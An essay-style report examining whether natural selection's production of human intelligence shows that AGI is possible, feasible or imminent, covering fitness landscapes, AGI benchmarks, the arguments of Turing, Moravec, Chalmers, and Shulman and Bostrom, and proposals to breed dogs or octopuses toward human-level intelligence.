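# Could selection produce human-level minds? Evolutionary arguments for the feasibility of artificial general intelligence

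## Selection, intelligence and three kinds of feasibility

Evolutionary arguments for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a made system with human-level intelligence, start from the fact that human intelligence arose on Earth through natural selection, a process with no plan and no knowledge of how brains work. Many writers infer that people, who can plan and know at least something about brains, can produce a comparable mind by breeding animals, running evolution inside a computer or ordinary engineering. How much this inference proves depends on how selection works, what exactly it produced and how strong a conclusion one draws. The claim that such a mind could exist is far weaker than the claim that someone will build one within ten years.

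### How selection works

Charles Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves, an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced the process to three conditions. A population changes while individuals differ from one another (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance).

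A simple calculation shows how fast selection can spread a trait. Suppose one wolf in a hundred has long legs, long-legged wolves leave 10% more surviving offspring than the rest, and cubs inherit their parent's type. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of long-legged to ordinary wolves, initially 1 to 99, by 1.1. After ten generations, about 2.6% of the wolves have long legs. After 48 generations about half do, and after 97 generations 99% do. Real advantages can be much larger. Lewontin cites a case in evening primroses where pollen with one version of a gene outcompetes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed that advantage, the losing version would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

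The three conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, one resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Selection can therefore also act on computer programs, as long as they vary, get copied at different rates and produce copies that resemble the originals.

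The conditions for selection also don't give evolution a particular direction. Many animals carry two copies of each gene, and sometimes those with two different versions do best. Selection then keeps both versions in the population, which stays as it is. Intelligence spreads only where more intelligent animals happen to leave more offspring than others, despite the food and the long childhood that a large brain requires.

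Three kinds of selection are easiest to tell apart by their fitness function, the rule or test that decides which variants get copied. In natural selection, nobody writes the rule, and prey, disease, weather and mates jointly determine which organisms reproduce. Artificial selection also works on living organisms and their genomes, but a breeder picks the parents and can select for milk yield, tameness or any other trait the breeder can observe. Simulated evolution works on programs or neural networks (networks of simple computing units with adjustable connections), and a programmer usually writes the fitness function as code.

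In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) writes that the programmer of an evolutionary algorithm, the standard form of simulated evolution, must supply more than the fitness function. The algorithm also needs a way to turn each stored description into a working system, and a procedure for reproduction, typically mutation plus the mixing of two parents. In nature, both of these evolved. A programmer could try to imitate that too, by programming only the physics of an artificial world and waiting for something in it to start copying itself. Hannun thinks this would take far more computation, most of it wasted on uninteresting behaviour, and that the experimenters might have trouble recognising intelligence if it appeared.

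### A search by small steps

We can think of evolution as a search through possible designs. There are far too many designs for random guessing to work. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, so a chain of 300 has 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390. As *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* points out, nobody could ever make them all.

In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith used a word game to explain how selection can still make progress. The player turns WORD into GENE by changing one letter at a time, with a real word at every stage: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Most of the more than 450,000 four-letter strings are gibberish, but the player never has to search through them, because each word is one letter away from another word. He argued that working proteins must neighbour other working proteins in the same way.

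For selection to favour each change, each step must be an improvement as well as a real word. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, a map on which each point is a genetic sequence, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and height stands for reproductive success. A population under selection climbs, but it may stop at a local optimum, a point higher than all its neighbours but lower than some summit elsewhere. Ogbunugafor and Hartl (2016), in *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space*, built such a landscape for Maynard Smith's game, using each word's frequency in printed books as its height. A simulated population starting at WORD moved through WORE to WERE, by far the most common word in the set, and stayed there, so it never reached GENE. The landscape can also change. In 1800 an uphill path led from GENE to BIRD through the Latin word BENE, but by 2000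 the rise of genetics had made GENE a local optimum and the path was gone.

Measurements of how often real organisms get stuck like this are mixed, and they mostly concern single molecules. *The Fitness of Beta-Lactamase Mutants Depends Nonlinearly on Resistance Level* describes a study by Weinreich and colleagues of five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme highly effective against an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but only 18 go uphill at every step. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), describes a more encouraging study, in which researchers measured over 260,000 variants of another bacterial enzyme. The landscape was full of local peaks, yet many uphill routes still led to the highest one, because with so many directions available there is often a way around the lower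 peaks.

I would not carry that encouragement straight over to brains.

 

Li and colleagues warn that such maps usually record growth, or a proxy for it, under simplified laboratory conditions. A brain develops in the embryo through a long process in which many genes regulate one another. Biologists have much less evidence about landscapes for traits that develop this way, and that evidence hints at tight constraints.

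The statistician Ronald Fisher used a geometric model, published in 1930, to explain why the steps are mostly small. In the model, an organism is some distance from the best combination of traits. A tiny change in a random direction has nearly an even chance of bringing it closer, but a change more than twice as long as that distance always leaves it farther away. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* concludes from the model that large mutations almost always harm organisms near a peak. The more traits an organism has to get right at once, the smaller the share of mutations that help. According to *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, later theorists found a larger role for large beneficial mutations than Fisher had, but confirmed that complexity slows adaptation.

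Small steps can still add up to large changes. Darwin's example was the eye, which could begin as a light-sensitive patch and improve through many rounds of selection, as long as each change was useful at the time. Selection cannot favour a change that is harmful now for the sake of a benefit a thousand generations later, whereas an engineer can tolerate a prototype that performs worse than the old model for years.

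### What a species acquires and what a person learns

An adult's abilities come both from selection, which altered the species' genome over generations, and from what the individual's brain learns from experience. Hannun estimates that evolution took nearly four billion years and childhood learning takes a few, a ratio of about 10^9. He admits that the two can't be compared directly, since learning may achieve far more in a given time than mutation does.

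Selection can build in a fixed response only to things that stay much the same for many generations. Where food, companions and dangers change within a lifetime, an inherited ability to learn is more useful than an inherited response. Humans have roughly this kind of ability. Some can solve integrals, although doing so never helped their ancestors leave more children. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* traces human intelligence to biology, culture and lifelong learning, and notes that evolution supplied stages of growth that suit different kinds of learning at different ages.

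Selection therefore produced a brain that can become an adult mind if other people bring it up. Anyone hoping to reproduce the result would need both the learner and a substitute for the upbringing. If the candidates in simulated evolution are learners, each has to do some learning before the fitness function can score it properly, which adds computation to every generation.

### What counts as human-level

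Human-level intelligence means cognitive performance that matches people's in virtually all domains of interest. AGI is a made system that has it, though people disagree about whether a bred animal or an evolved program counts as made. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and report that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001.

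The phrase "virtually all domains" matters in that definition because real systems have very uneven abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. They scored systems in ten areas worth 10% each, so that 100% would mean AGI. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, got 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A single total can therefore be very misleading, and these totals are little guide to later systems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and proposes a family of averages that penalise imbalance increasingly heavily. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking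 a root, GPT-5's overall score would be zero because of its zero for memory storage.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would score it separately on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, rather than give it a single total. On their account, a system that falls below the median person on any faculty has a significant weakness. This test is more demanding than it looks. Half the sample falls below the median on each faculty, so if the ten were independent, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but many intelligent people would still fail.

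Some critics reject the human standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. That may be a good reason to drop the word "general", but it does little to weaken the evolutionary argument, which depends only on the level of intelligence that evolution reached, however specialised that intelligence may be.

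A more important mismatch is that a system could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI while lacking much of what selection produced. The definition deliberately leaves out motor skills, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that it excludes autonomous agency and doesn't settle whether performance on request is enough. Animals had to move and to act unprompted.

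### Possible, feasible, soon

Claims about AGI come in three strengths. AGI is possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is feasible if people could produce it with means they can attain. It will come soon if people will produce it within some stated time. Each claim implies those before it but not those after it.

In 1500 anyone who watched a gull could see that a body heavier than air can fly, but not whether people could build a flying machine. That depended on materials, power and control. People who strapped on wings and flapped them found that human arms were too weak. The Wright brothers made their powered flights in December 1903 with a petrol engine and propellers instead of flapping wings. Their success shows that the earlier failures were poor evidence against flight by other means.

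Even if a scholar in 1500 had somehow known that people would fly one day, he also could not have worked out from watching a gull whether it would take forty years or four hundred. To make a better estimate, he would have needed to know the state of engines and materials, and how quickly they were improving.

If human brains work by physical processes, they show that matter can be arranged into a human-level mind. Whether people could arrange it themselves depends on further facts, such as how lucky evolution was and how much computation it would take to repeat. What counts as attainable also depends on the time and resources available. A breeding programme that needed a hundred thousand years, or a simulation that needed more electricity than the world generates, might be feasible for a patient and wealthy civilisation, but would be no use to anyone planning for this century.

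## The evolutionary argument, premise by premise

Turing (1950) compared building an intelligent machine with evolution because he was looking for a way to save programmers some work. He had proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and he guessed that the machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, provided they discarded nothing.

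Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, the alterations to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that would fix it instead of waiting for a random mutation.

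This plan of work doesn't yet use evolution's success as evidence that the plan will succeed. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He also hoped that a newborn's brain is like a blank notebook, with so little mechanism in it that a programmer could easily write something similar. If selection has built a great deal of mechanism into the newborn brain, the experimenter has far more to find.

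### Birds, bats and computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) used evolution as evidence in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* to suggest that intelligence need not be as difficult to construct as people sometimes assume. Octopuses and mammals descend from a common ancestor that had only a primitive nerve net, and he counted members of both lineages as intelligent.

Moravec extended the argument from animals to engineering by arguing that evolution and technology search in essentially the same way. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines, and both face the same combinatorial explosion. Suppose a device has twelve parts, each of ten possible kinds. A designer who tests only complete devices faces 10^12 combinations. A designer who first perfects four subassemblies of three parts each tests 1,000 combinations for each, or 4,000 in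 all, plus some planning of how the four fit together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible device, but the designer can finish the search in a lifetime. Moravec thought evolution had worked in stages like this, from amino acids through proteins, cells and organs to animals, and that human culture does the same thing much faster.

The saving depends on being able to tell whether a subassembly is good before the rest of the device exists. This is easy enough for a carburettor, but it may not be for a component of a mind.

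In a second essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) stated outright the claim that connects nature with engineering. He wrote that if something evolved, designing an equally good thing cannot be impossibly difficult. He also wrote that nature contains nothing too difficult for our technology to build, but this is the same claim reworded, so neither version can support the other. The claim was also false of the technology of 1978, since nobody could build a mouse. It has to be about what technology will eventually be able to build, which is what Moravec was trying to show.

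Both essays compare intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and within a few decades of their first successes people had far surpassed the animals. Moravec's main lesson from this history was that flight depends on having enough engine power for the weight. Even a shingle will fly with enough power, but flight is very difficult with too little, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered aircraft.

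He thought computers were still at the steam stage. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second on images of a million pixels, while a PDP-10, the usual research computer of the time, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation. That made the machine 1.6 million times too slow. He believed electronics could close a gap of about a millionfold within a decade.

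Watching birds gives no clue to the date, so Moravec bases his timetable on the growth of computing power. He seems to have become a little more cautious over time. In May 1976 he expected people to match evolution's achievement "in short order", but in the 1978 version he allows about as long as other technological accomplishments have taken.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned file dated 29 May 1976 and kept among the papers of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, is an early reply. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, but suggests that existing computers might manage it if someone programmed them well enough. On this view, AI lacked ideas rather than computing power, and trends in electronics could not predict when those ideas would arrive. It also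 notes that evolution cannot reach some possible designs. That is a good reason not to assume that AI must copy animal brains, and it means that engineers may have easier routes than the one evolution took.

### Mechanical and without miracles

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the reasoning out as premises and a conclusion. His larger subject was the possibility that human-level AI would lead to systems far more intelligent than people, and he first needed a reason to expect human-level AI at all. One of his reasons was this argument:

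1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, human-level AI will exist before long.

Chalmers suggests reading "before long" as within centuries, which is a much weaker claim than Moravec's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers also assumes that people use a capacity if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He needs this assumption to get from the second premise, which is about what people can do, to a conclusion about what will happen.

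Chalmers's conclusion would still stand if every government permanently banned the research, because it makes an exception for defeaters and the ban would be one. The argument therefore supports the claim that human-level AI is feasible within some centuries. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but he gave that as his own estimate and did not derive it from evolution.

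A critic could reject the second premise by arguing that evolution had advantages engineers can't count on. Chalmers mentions that a superintelligence may have intervened, or some other nonmechanical process may have helped. The history may also have been too complex for anyone to duplicate, or evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with such objections, he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The first now claims that evolution produced human-level intelligence in that way, and the second claims that if it did, people can produce human-level AI.

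The words have to appear in both premises. They make the second premise easier to accept, because people then have to match only a process that worked by ordinary causes. But the conclusion then follows only if evolution was such a process, so the first premise has to include that claim. Someone who thinks God guided evolution must therefore reject the first premise, rather than accept it and dispute the second. This makes it clear that the disagreement is about what happened in the past.

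The drawback is that the first premise now goes beyond textbook biology. Fossils and genes are good evidence that humans evolved by ordinary causes, but it is harder to establish from them that this took no extraordinary luck, because any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

The added words also do not answer the objection from complexity, which the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky pressed in a commentary. A process can be entirely mechanical and free of miracles and still be too long and intricate for anyone to reproduce. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that engineers don't need to reproduce the whole history. They need a process similar enough to produce an intelligent system, and it can take a quite different route. He admits he has no knockdown argument that such a process will be simple enough.

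Because of complexity and luck, he ultimately gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role. His main argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be human-level AI. That argument doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was, because it starts from the brain that evolution already produced.

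### Two ways to use evolution's example

Nothing in Chalmers's premises settles whether engineers are supposed to imitate evolution or merely take heart from it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate these two uses and write out an argument for each. Both arguments begin in the same way:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.

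What they call the argument from problem difficulty continues:

3. If producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms takes a different course after the second premise:

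3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection carried out in the relevant part of our past, as long as that process was non-hard.
4. Therefore people will before long be able to obtain results comparable to some of evolution's by running evolutionary algorithms, and these results will include systems with human-level intelligence.

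Shulman and Bostrom explain "non-hard" by contrasting two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. Many possibilities lie between these. For example, if one in a million planets with life produced human-level intelligence, someone repeating evolution in a computer would need a million attempts on average.

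The argument from problem difficulty is about the whole range of possible programs for intelligence. Evolution found one by blind search, which suggests that such programs are not very hard to find. Engineers can then search for one by any method they like, without understanding or copying what evolution did, as long as they search well.

Under the argument from evolutionary algorithms, the programmers can be much less clever, because they can use evolution as a method as well as a reason for optimism, and the computer does most of the searching. But the search requires far more computing. Shulman and Bostrom find that a straightforward rerun of evolution would be far out of reach even after another century of progress at the usual pace, though they leave open how much computing a cleverer search could save. Slow computers would therefore be a serious problem for this argument, but they would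 trouble the argument from problem difficulty only if every workable program also needed enormous computers.

The conclusions also differ in strength. The conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty is that engineers will succeed before long, which is a prediction with vague timing. The conclusion of the argument from evolutionary algorithms is only that people will be able to repeat evolution's result before long. This is a claim about feasibility, and it would be true even if nobody ever ran the program. Without the words "before long", it would mean only that people could repeat the result if they ever had enough computing power, which is compatible with a wait of ten thousand years.

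The difference between evidence and method also bears on a complaint by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. After hearing Chalmers lecture in New York, he wrote that Chalmers had muddled together natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. Whatever happened in the lecture, the complaint doesn't apply to the evolutionary argument in the published paper, because its premises concern what evolution did in nature. Chalmers mentions evolving a population of AI systems only afterwards, as one possible route alongside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning. He states that the argument doesn't establish which route will succeed first. His list doesn't include breeding animals, the usual meaning of artificial selection.

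Pigliucci would have had a better case against a passage in Chalmers's later reply. There Chalmers describes the inference this way: because evolution produced intelligence, we can expect artificial evolution to produce it too. That step depends on a premise about computing power, which Shulman and Bostrom state and Chalmers doesn't. Even so, leaving out a premise is a different mistake from confusing three kinds of selection.

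Pigliucci also objected that talk of defeaters reduces the argument to "it will happen unless something prevents it". The published definition of a defeater is narrower. If building a human-level mind turned out to be beyond human ability, that would make the second premise false rather than count as a defeater.

### How much to expect of engineers

The argument from problem difficulty needs a reason to think that engineers can manage a problem blind evolution could solve. Turing pointed to the experimenter's intelligence, and Moravec to the speed of cultural and technological change. Chalmers likewise expects people to be much faster than evolution because they can use their intelligence. These may all be good reasons, but none of them follows from the fact that evolution produced human minds. Shulman and Bostrom insist that optimism about human problem-solving, or about AI researchers in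 particular, is a separate premise that needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Without such evidence, the argument from problem difficulty risks being circular.

They add that too much optimism about engineers would make evolution's example unnecessary. If engineers can be expected to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, it no longer matters how difficult human intelligence was to evolve.

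A hypothetical case with invented numbers shows when the example does matter. Suppose Anna gives engineers a 90% chance of building AGI if intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, and a 20% chance if it was hard. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so her overall estimate is 55%. New evidence from biology then raises her probability that it was easy to 80%, and her estimate rises to 76%. Her colleague Ben gives engineers a 95% chance in both cases, and Carla gives them a 5% chance in both, so the same evidence gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate.

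Evidence from evolution can therefore change the estimates only of people like Anna, who think that engineers will succeed if the problem is fairly easy and will probably fail if it isn't. That view seems reasonable for most engineering problems. But how much her estimate changes depends on the gap between her 90% and 20% figures, both of which she has to get from the record of engineering.

### Is the brain a machine?

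Shulman and Bostrom call the first premise, that evolution produced human intelligence, well established and don't discuss it further. More people disagree with the premise when it includes the words Chalmers added.

Some people believe that a designer intervened at decisive moments in evolution. If they are right, an unguided process did not produce human intelligence, so we can't infer that foresight would let us produce it faster. The designer's work would still show that an intelligent being can make human minds, but that being might be far more capable than human engineers. Chalmers finds it plausible that evolution needed no such help, though he gives no detailed reply. Support for his view has to come from biology. The test-tube experiments with RNA show that selection can work without guidance after the initial set-up, but copying molecules is much simpler than building a brain.

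Chalmers also answers objections about the brain itself, mainly to defend his argument from brain emulation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded from this that a human mind, which can see that such a statement is true, must be more sophisticated than any machine. The weak point in this reasoning is usually that a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a brain. Chalmers holds that arguments of this kind fail.

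The physicist Roger Penrose also denies that any computer could reproduce human thinking, but he does not think the brain is supernatural. He argues that it depends on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be a computer. If brains use such processes, engineers might build devices that use them too.

This reply helps the argument from problem difficulty more than the argument from evolutionary algorithms. If Penrose were right, engineers could still hope to build an intelligent quantum device, so the argument from problem difficulty would survive, though the engineers' job would be harder. But evolutionary algorithms running on ordinary computers would never produce a human-level mind, because no program on such a machine could have one. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore requires the brain's abilities to be computable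 as well as mechanical.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord draws a stronger conclusion, that humans exceed ordinary computation and AI is confined to it. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that humans exceed it. He adds that if they do, and humans are natural systems, then nature contains processes that go beyond computation, and there is no obvious reason why an artificial system could not use them.

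Dualism is harder to dismiss on engineering grounds. Dualists like René Descartes believe that the mind is partly nonphysical and that the nonphysical part affects what the brain does. If that part appears by some regular law whenever matter is organised like a human brain, an engineer who organised matter in the same way would get it too. If it enters each person from outside nature, selection shaped the body but did not produce the intelligence, and the first premise is false.

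Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this strong form and thinks the evidence so far favours a mechanical brain. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. Turing was uneasy about the mechanical view because he believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and that accepting it would cast doubt on the idea that bodies obey physical laws. Few scientists would now accept that evidence. In support of the mechanical view, he compared explaining the mind to peeling an onion. Each mental operation that people explain mechanically is a skin removed, and there may be nothing inside the last one. He didn't claim that this argument was convincing.

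The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. This objection matters less here than it would in deciding whether to pity the system, because this report uses "human-level intelligence" to mean human-level performance. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of his argument.

A less metaphysical difficulty is specifying what evolution produced. The research group AI Impacts (2022) points out that no single brain can match every other brain at every task. A surgeon usually can't also design bridges and translate Persian poetry. One brain is a sufficient example if AGI has to equal an ordinary educated adult, but if it has to equal the best specialist in each field, the existing example is the human population as a whole.

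On either reading, the first premise establishes only possibility. AI Impacts uses Niagara Falls to illustrate the gap between what is possible and what people can do. The exact arrangement of water there over the last ten minutes was clearly possible, since it occurred, yet people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. AI Impacts thinks that the obstacles in that case don't seem to apply to superhuman intelligence. The comparison favours AI in one respect, because very many different arrangements of matter might be intelligent, while only one counts as that particular waterfall. But knowing that brains exist isn't enough to know how to build a mind.

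### The premises still open

Suppose that evolution and the brain are both mechanical. The arguments then still depend on these claims:

- Human intelligence did not require extraordinary luck. Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments use this premise, and the existence of humans is not enough to establish it.
- Engineers can manage what evolution managed without such luck. The argument from problem difficulty depends on this, and the evidence has to come largely from what engineers have achieved.
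- Computers can carry out as much useful search as evolution did. This matters to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and the answer depends on how much of evolution's work a programmer can skip.
- People who are able to build AGI will go ahead. Shulman and Bostrom grant this, and Chalmers protects his conclusion with defeaters. AI Impacts expects large economic incentives but calls the step relatively uncertain, because legal or social penalties could cancel them.
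- The product has to be a machine. All three of these authors write about artificial or machine intelligence, but a breeder who starts with a living animal already has a working brain, and would need neither a design for one nor a computer on which to evolve it.

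## Breeding animals towards human-level intelligence

A breeder who wanted a human-level mind would let only the cleverest dogs or octopuses reproduce, for as many generations as it took. Selective breeding has already changed animals enormously. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) puts the change from wolf to chihuahua at 5,000 generations, and from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people at 200,000. Whether breeding could produce a human-level mind is a separate question from whether that mind would count as artificial intelligence.

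### Dogs in 600 years, octopuses in 50

Pearson (2022), in *Artificially Selecting for Intelligence in Dogs to Produce Human-level IQ*, claims that selective breeding could give dogs human-level intelligence within 100 generations, or about 600 years. Six years per generation is a generous allowance, since most dogs can breed by the age of two.

Pearson is an electrical engineer, and his plan centres on the border collie. According to Mind Matters' *Can a Dog Be Bred To Be As Smart As a Human?*, he considers a border collie about as intelligent as a three-year-old child and about 40% more intelligent than an average dog. He places it at 35 on the human IQ scale, where the average person scores 100, but acknowledges that converting IQ from one species to another is "very much an imperfect science".

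Mind Matters, whose publisher promotes intelligent design, raises several objections. One is that if we can't breed chimpanzees to human-level intelligence, we have no reason to expect it of dogs. But nobody has bred chimpanzees for intelligence over 100 generations, which would take well over a thousand years, so we don't know that it would fail. Another is that nobody knows what consciousness is, but that doesn't matter if the goal is human-level performance. The anatomical objection is better, because a dog's brain would probably need major restructuring to support human abilities, and Pearson leaves detailed anatomy outside the scope of his paper.

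*Save Humanity! Breed Sapient Octopuses!*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an even faster programme. Its author wants researchers to have years to study a human-level mind before anyone builds a more powerful one. The programme would use the larger Pacific striped octopus, which matures in six months, lives about two years and, unlike most octopuses, survives mating. The author supposes that octopuses start with a tenth of human intelligence and that breeders, helped by genetic tests and gene editing, could add 5% a generation. Intelligence would then increase about 11.5-fold in fifty generations, enough to reach the human level.

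It would be unfair to treat this as a worked-out plan, since one reply mentions that the post carried a humour tag, and the post ends by accusing anyone who disagrees of siding with the transistors. But the people replying took the idea seriously and found real problems with it. One pointed out that researchers had struggled for more than 40 years to raise octopuses through successive generations, and had recently managed it only with a different species. Another asked what would happen once breeders had used up all the helpful genes that octopuses already have, which is a serious problem for Pearson as well.

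### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a simple formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the average of their generation. Heritability, in this formula, is the share of the variation among animals that comes from genetic effects that simply add up, so parents pass them on reliably. The response is how far the next generation's average moves.

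Suppose that dogs' scores on an intelligence test follow a bell curve, so that about two-thirds of the dogs score within one standard deviation of the average. If a breeder breeds only the top 10%, the parents will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the whole group's average. With a heritability of 0.3, their puppies will average 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53, standard deviations above the previous generation. The puppies don't inherit the other 70% of their parents' advantage because it came from luck, upbringing, errors in the test and combinations of genes that break up when animals reproduce.

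The assumed heritability of 0.3 is fairly plausible. Lord, Sohrab and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic testing predicts appearance but not behavior in dogs*, describe dog behaviour as only moderately heritable. They also think that useful genetic predictions of complex traits will require very large numbers of individually tested dogs. This would make it difficult to select embryos or eggs by their genes, because breeders must first find out which genes matter.

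One standard deviation on the human IQ scale is 15 points, so Pearson's collie, with an IQ of 35, is 65 points or 4.3 standard deviations below the average person. At a gain of half a standard deviation per generation, the breeder's equation predicts that selection would close that gap in nine generations, which is under twenty years at two years per generation.

This estimate is not credible because it uses the wrong units. The 15 points are the standard deviation among people, but the breeder's equation requires the standard deviation among dogs. Nobody knows how many of the dog's standard deviations separate a dog from a person. There may be no such number, since people can do things, such as follow a proof, that dogs can't do at all.

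The octopus calculation has a similar flaw. Intelligence has no natural zero, so "a tenth of human intelligence" has no clear meaning. Steady 5% growth also means that each generation gains more than the last. This requires the differences among octopuses to grow in proportion to their average, but prolonged selection usually shrinks these differences.

### How far selection can carry a population

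Multiplying 0.53 standard deviations per generation by 100 generations gives 53 standard deviations. For human height, where a standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, people would be 3.7 metres taller than today. But the equation predicts only the next generation, so a breeder has to measure heritability again as the population changes.

Even so, a population can contain the gene versions needed for a trait far beyond what any of its members shows. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) argues this for human intelligence. If 10,000 genes each have a helpful and an unhelpful version, equally common and equal in effect, then drawing a person's genes is like tossing 10,000 coins. The average person has 5,000 helpful versions and the standard deviation is 50, so someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. That combination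 is so unlikely that no such person has ever lived, but every helpful version is already present somewhere in the population, and selection can gradually bring them together.

The ceiling in this model, measured in standard deviations, is the square root of the number of genes, so having 400 genes instead of 10,000 would lower it from 100 to 20. The model also assumes that each gene adds the same amount however many other helpful versions an animal has. Biologists can check that within the normal range, but nobody has checked it at 100 standard deviations, where the animals' heads might overheat or the animals might fail to develop. Hsu is also writing about people, who already have human-level brains. The same amount of hidden variation in dogs might produce a dog that is exceptionally intelligent for its species but still well below human level.

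A real breeding programme would normally stop short of the ceiling, because some helpful versions of genes are lost by chance before selection can spread them. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated how much a breeder can expect to gain before the variation runs out. If N is the effective population size (in the simplest case, the number of parents in each generation), each gene passes to the next generation in 2N copies, and chance removes about 1/(2N) of the useful variation each time. If the first generation gains R, the second gains R × (1 − 1/(2N)), the third R × (1 − 1/(2N))², and so on. Summed over all generations, the gains come to 2N × R.

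The total gain is therefore 2N times the gain in the first generation, and half of it arrives within about 1.4N generations. Both results assume that the genes' effects add up and that each effect is small. If helpful gene versions are rare, or work only in animals that inherit two copies, the total can be considerably larger. If a few genes have large effects, selection soon spreads their best versions to every animal, and progress may stop much earlier.

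This creates a trade-off between fast gains and a large total gain. A breeder who keeps only the very best animals gains quickly, but with so few parents the population also loses variation quickly, which limits the total gain. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* describes the same trade-off. The table applies Robertson's formula to three dog-breeding programmes, all with a heritability of 0.3. Gains are in standard deviations of the original population.

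| Dogs tested per generation | Parents kept | First gain | Gain after 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.53 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.24 | 15 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.53 | 42 | 105 |

With 100 dogs to test, the breeder who breeds from half of them makes slower progress at first but eventually gets much further. Robertson showed that breeding from half always gives the highest eventual limit for a given number of animals tested. The third programme is nearly as fast as the first and goes much further, but it requires raising and testing 1,000 dogs in every generation for centuries.

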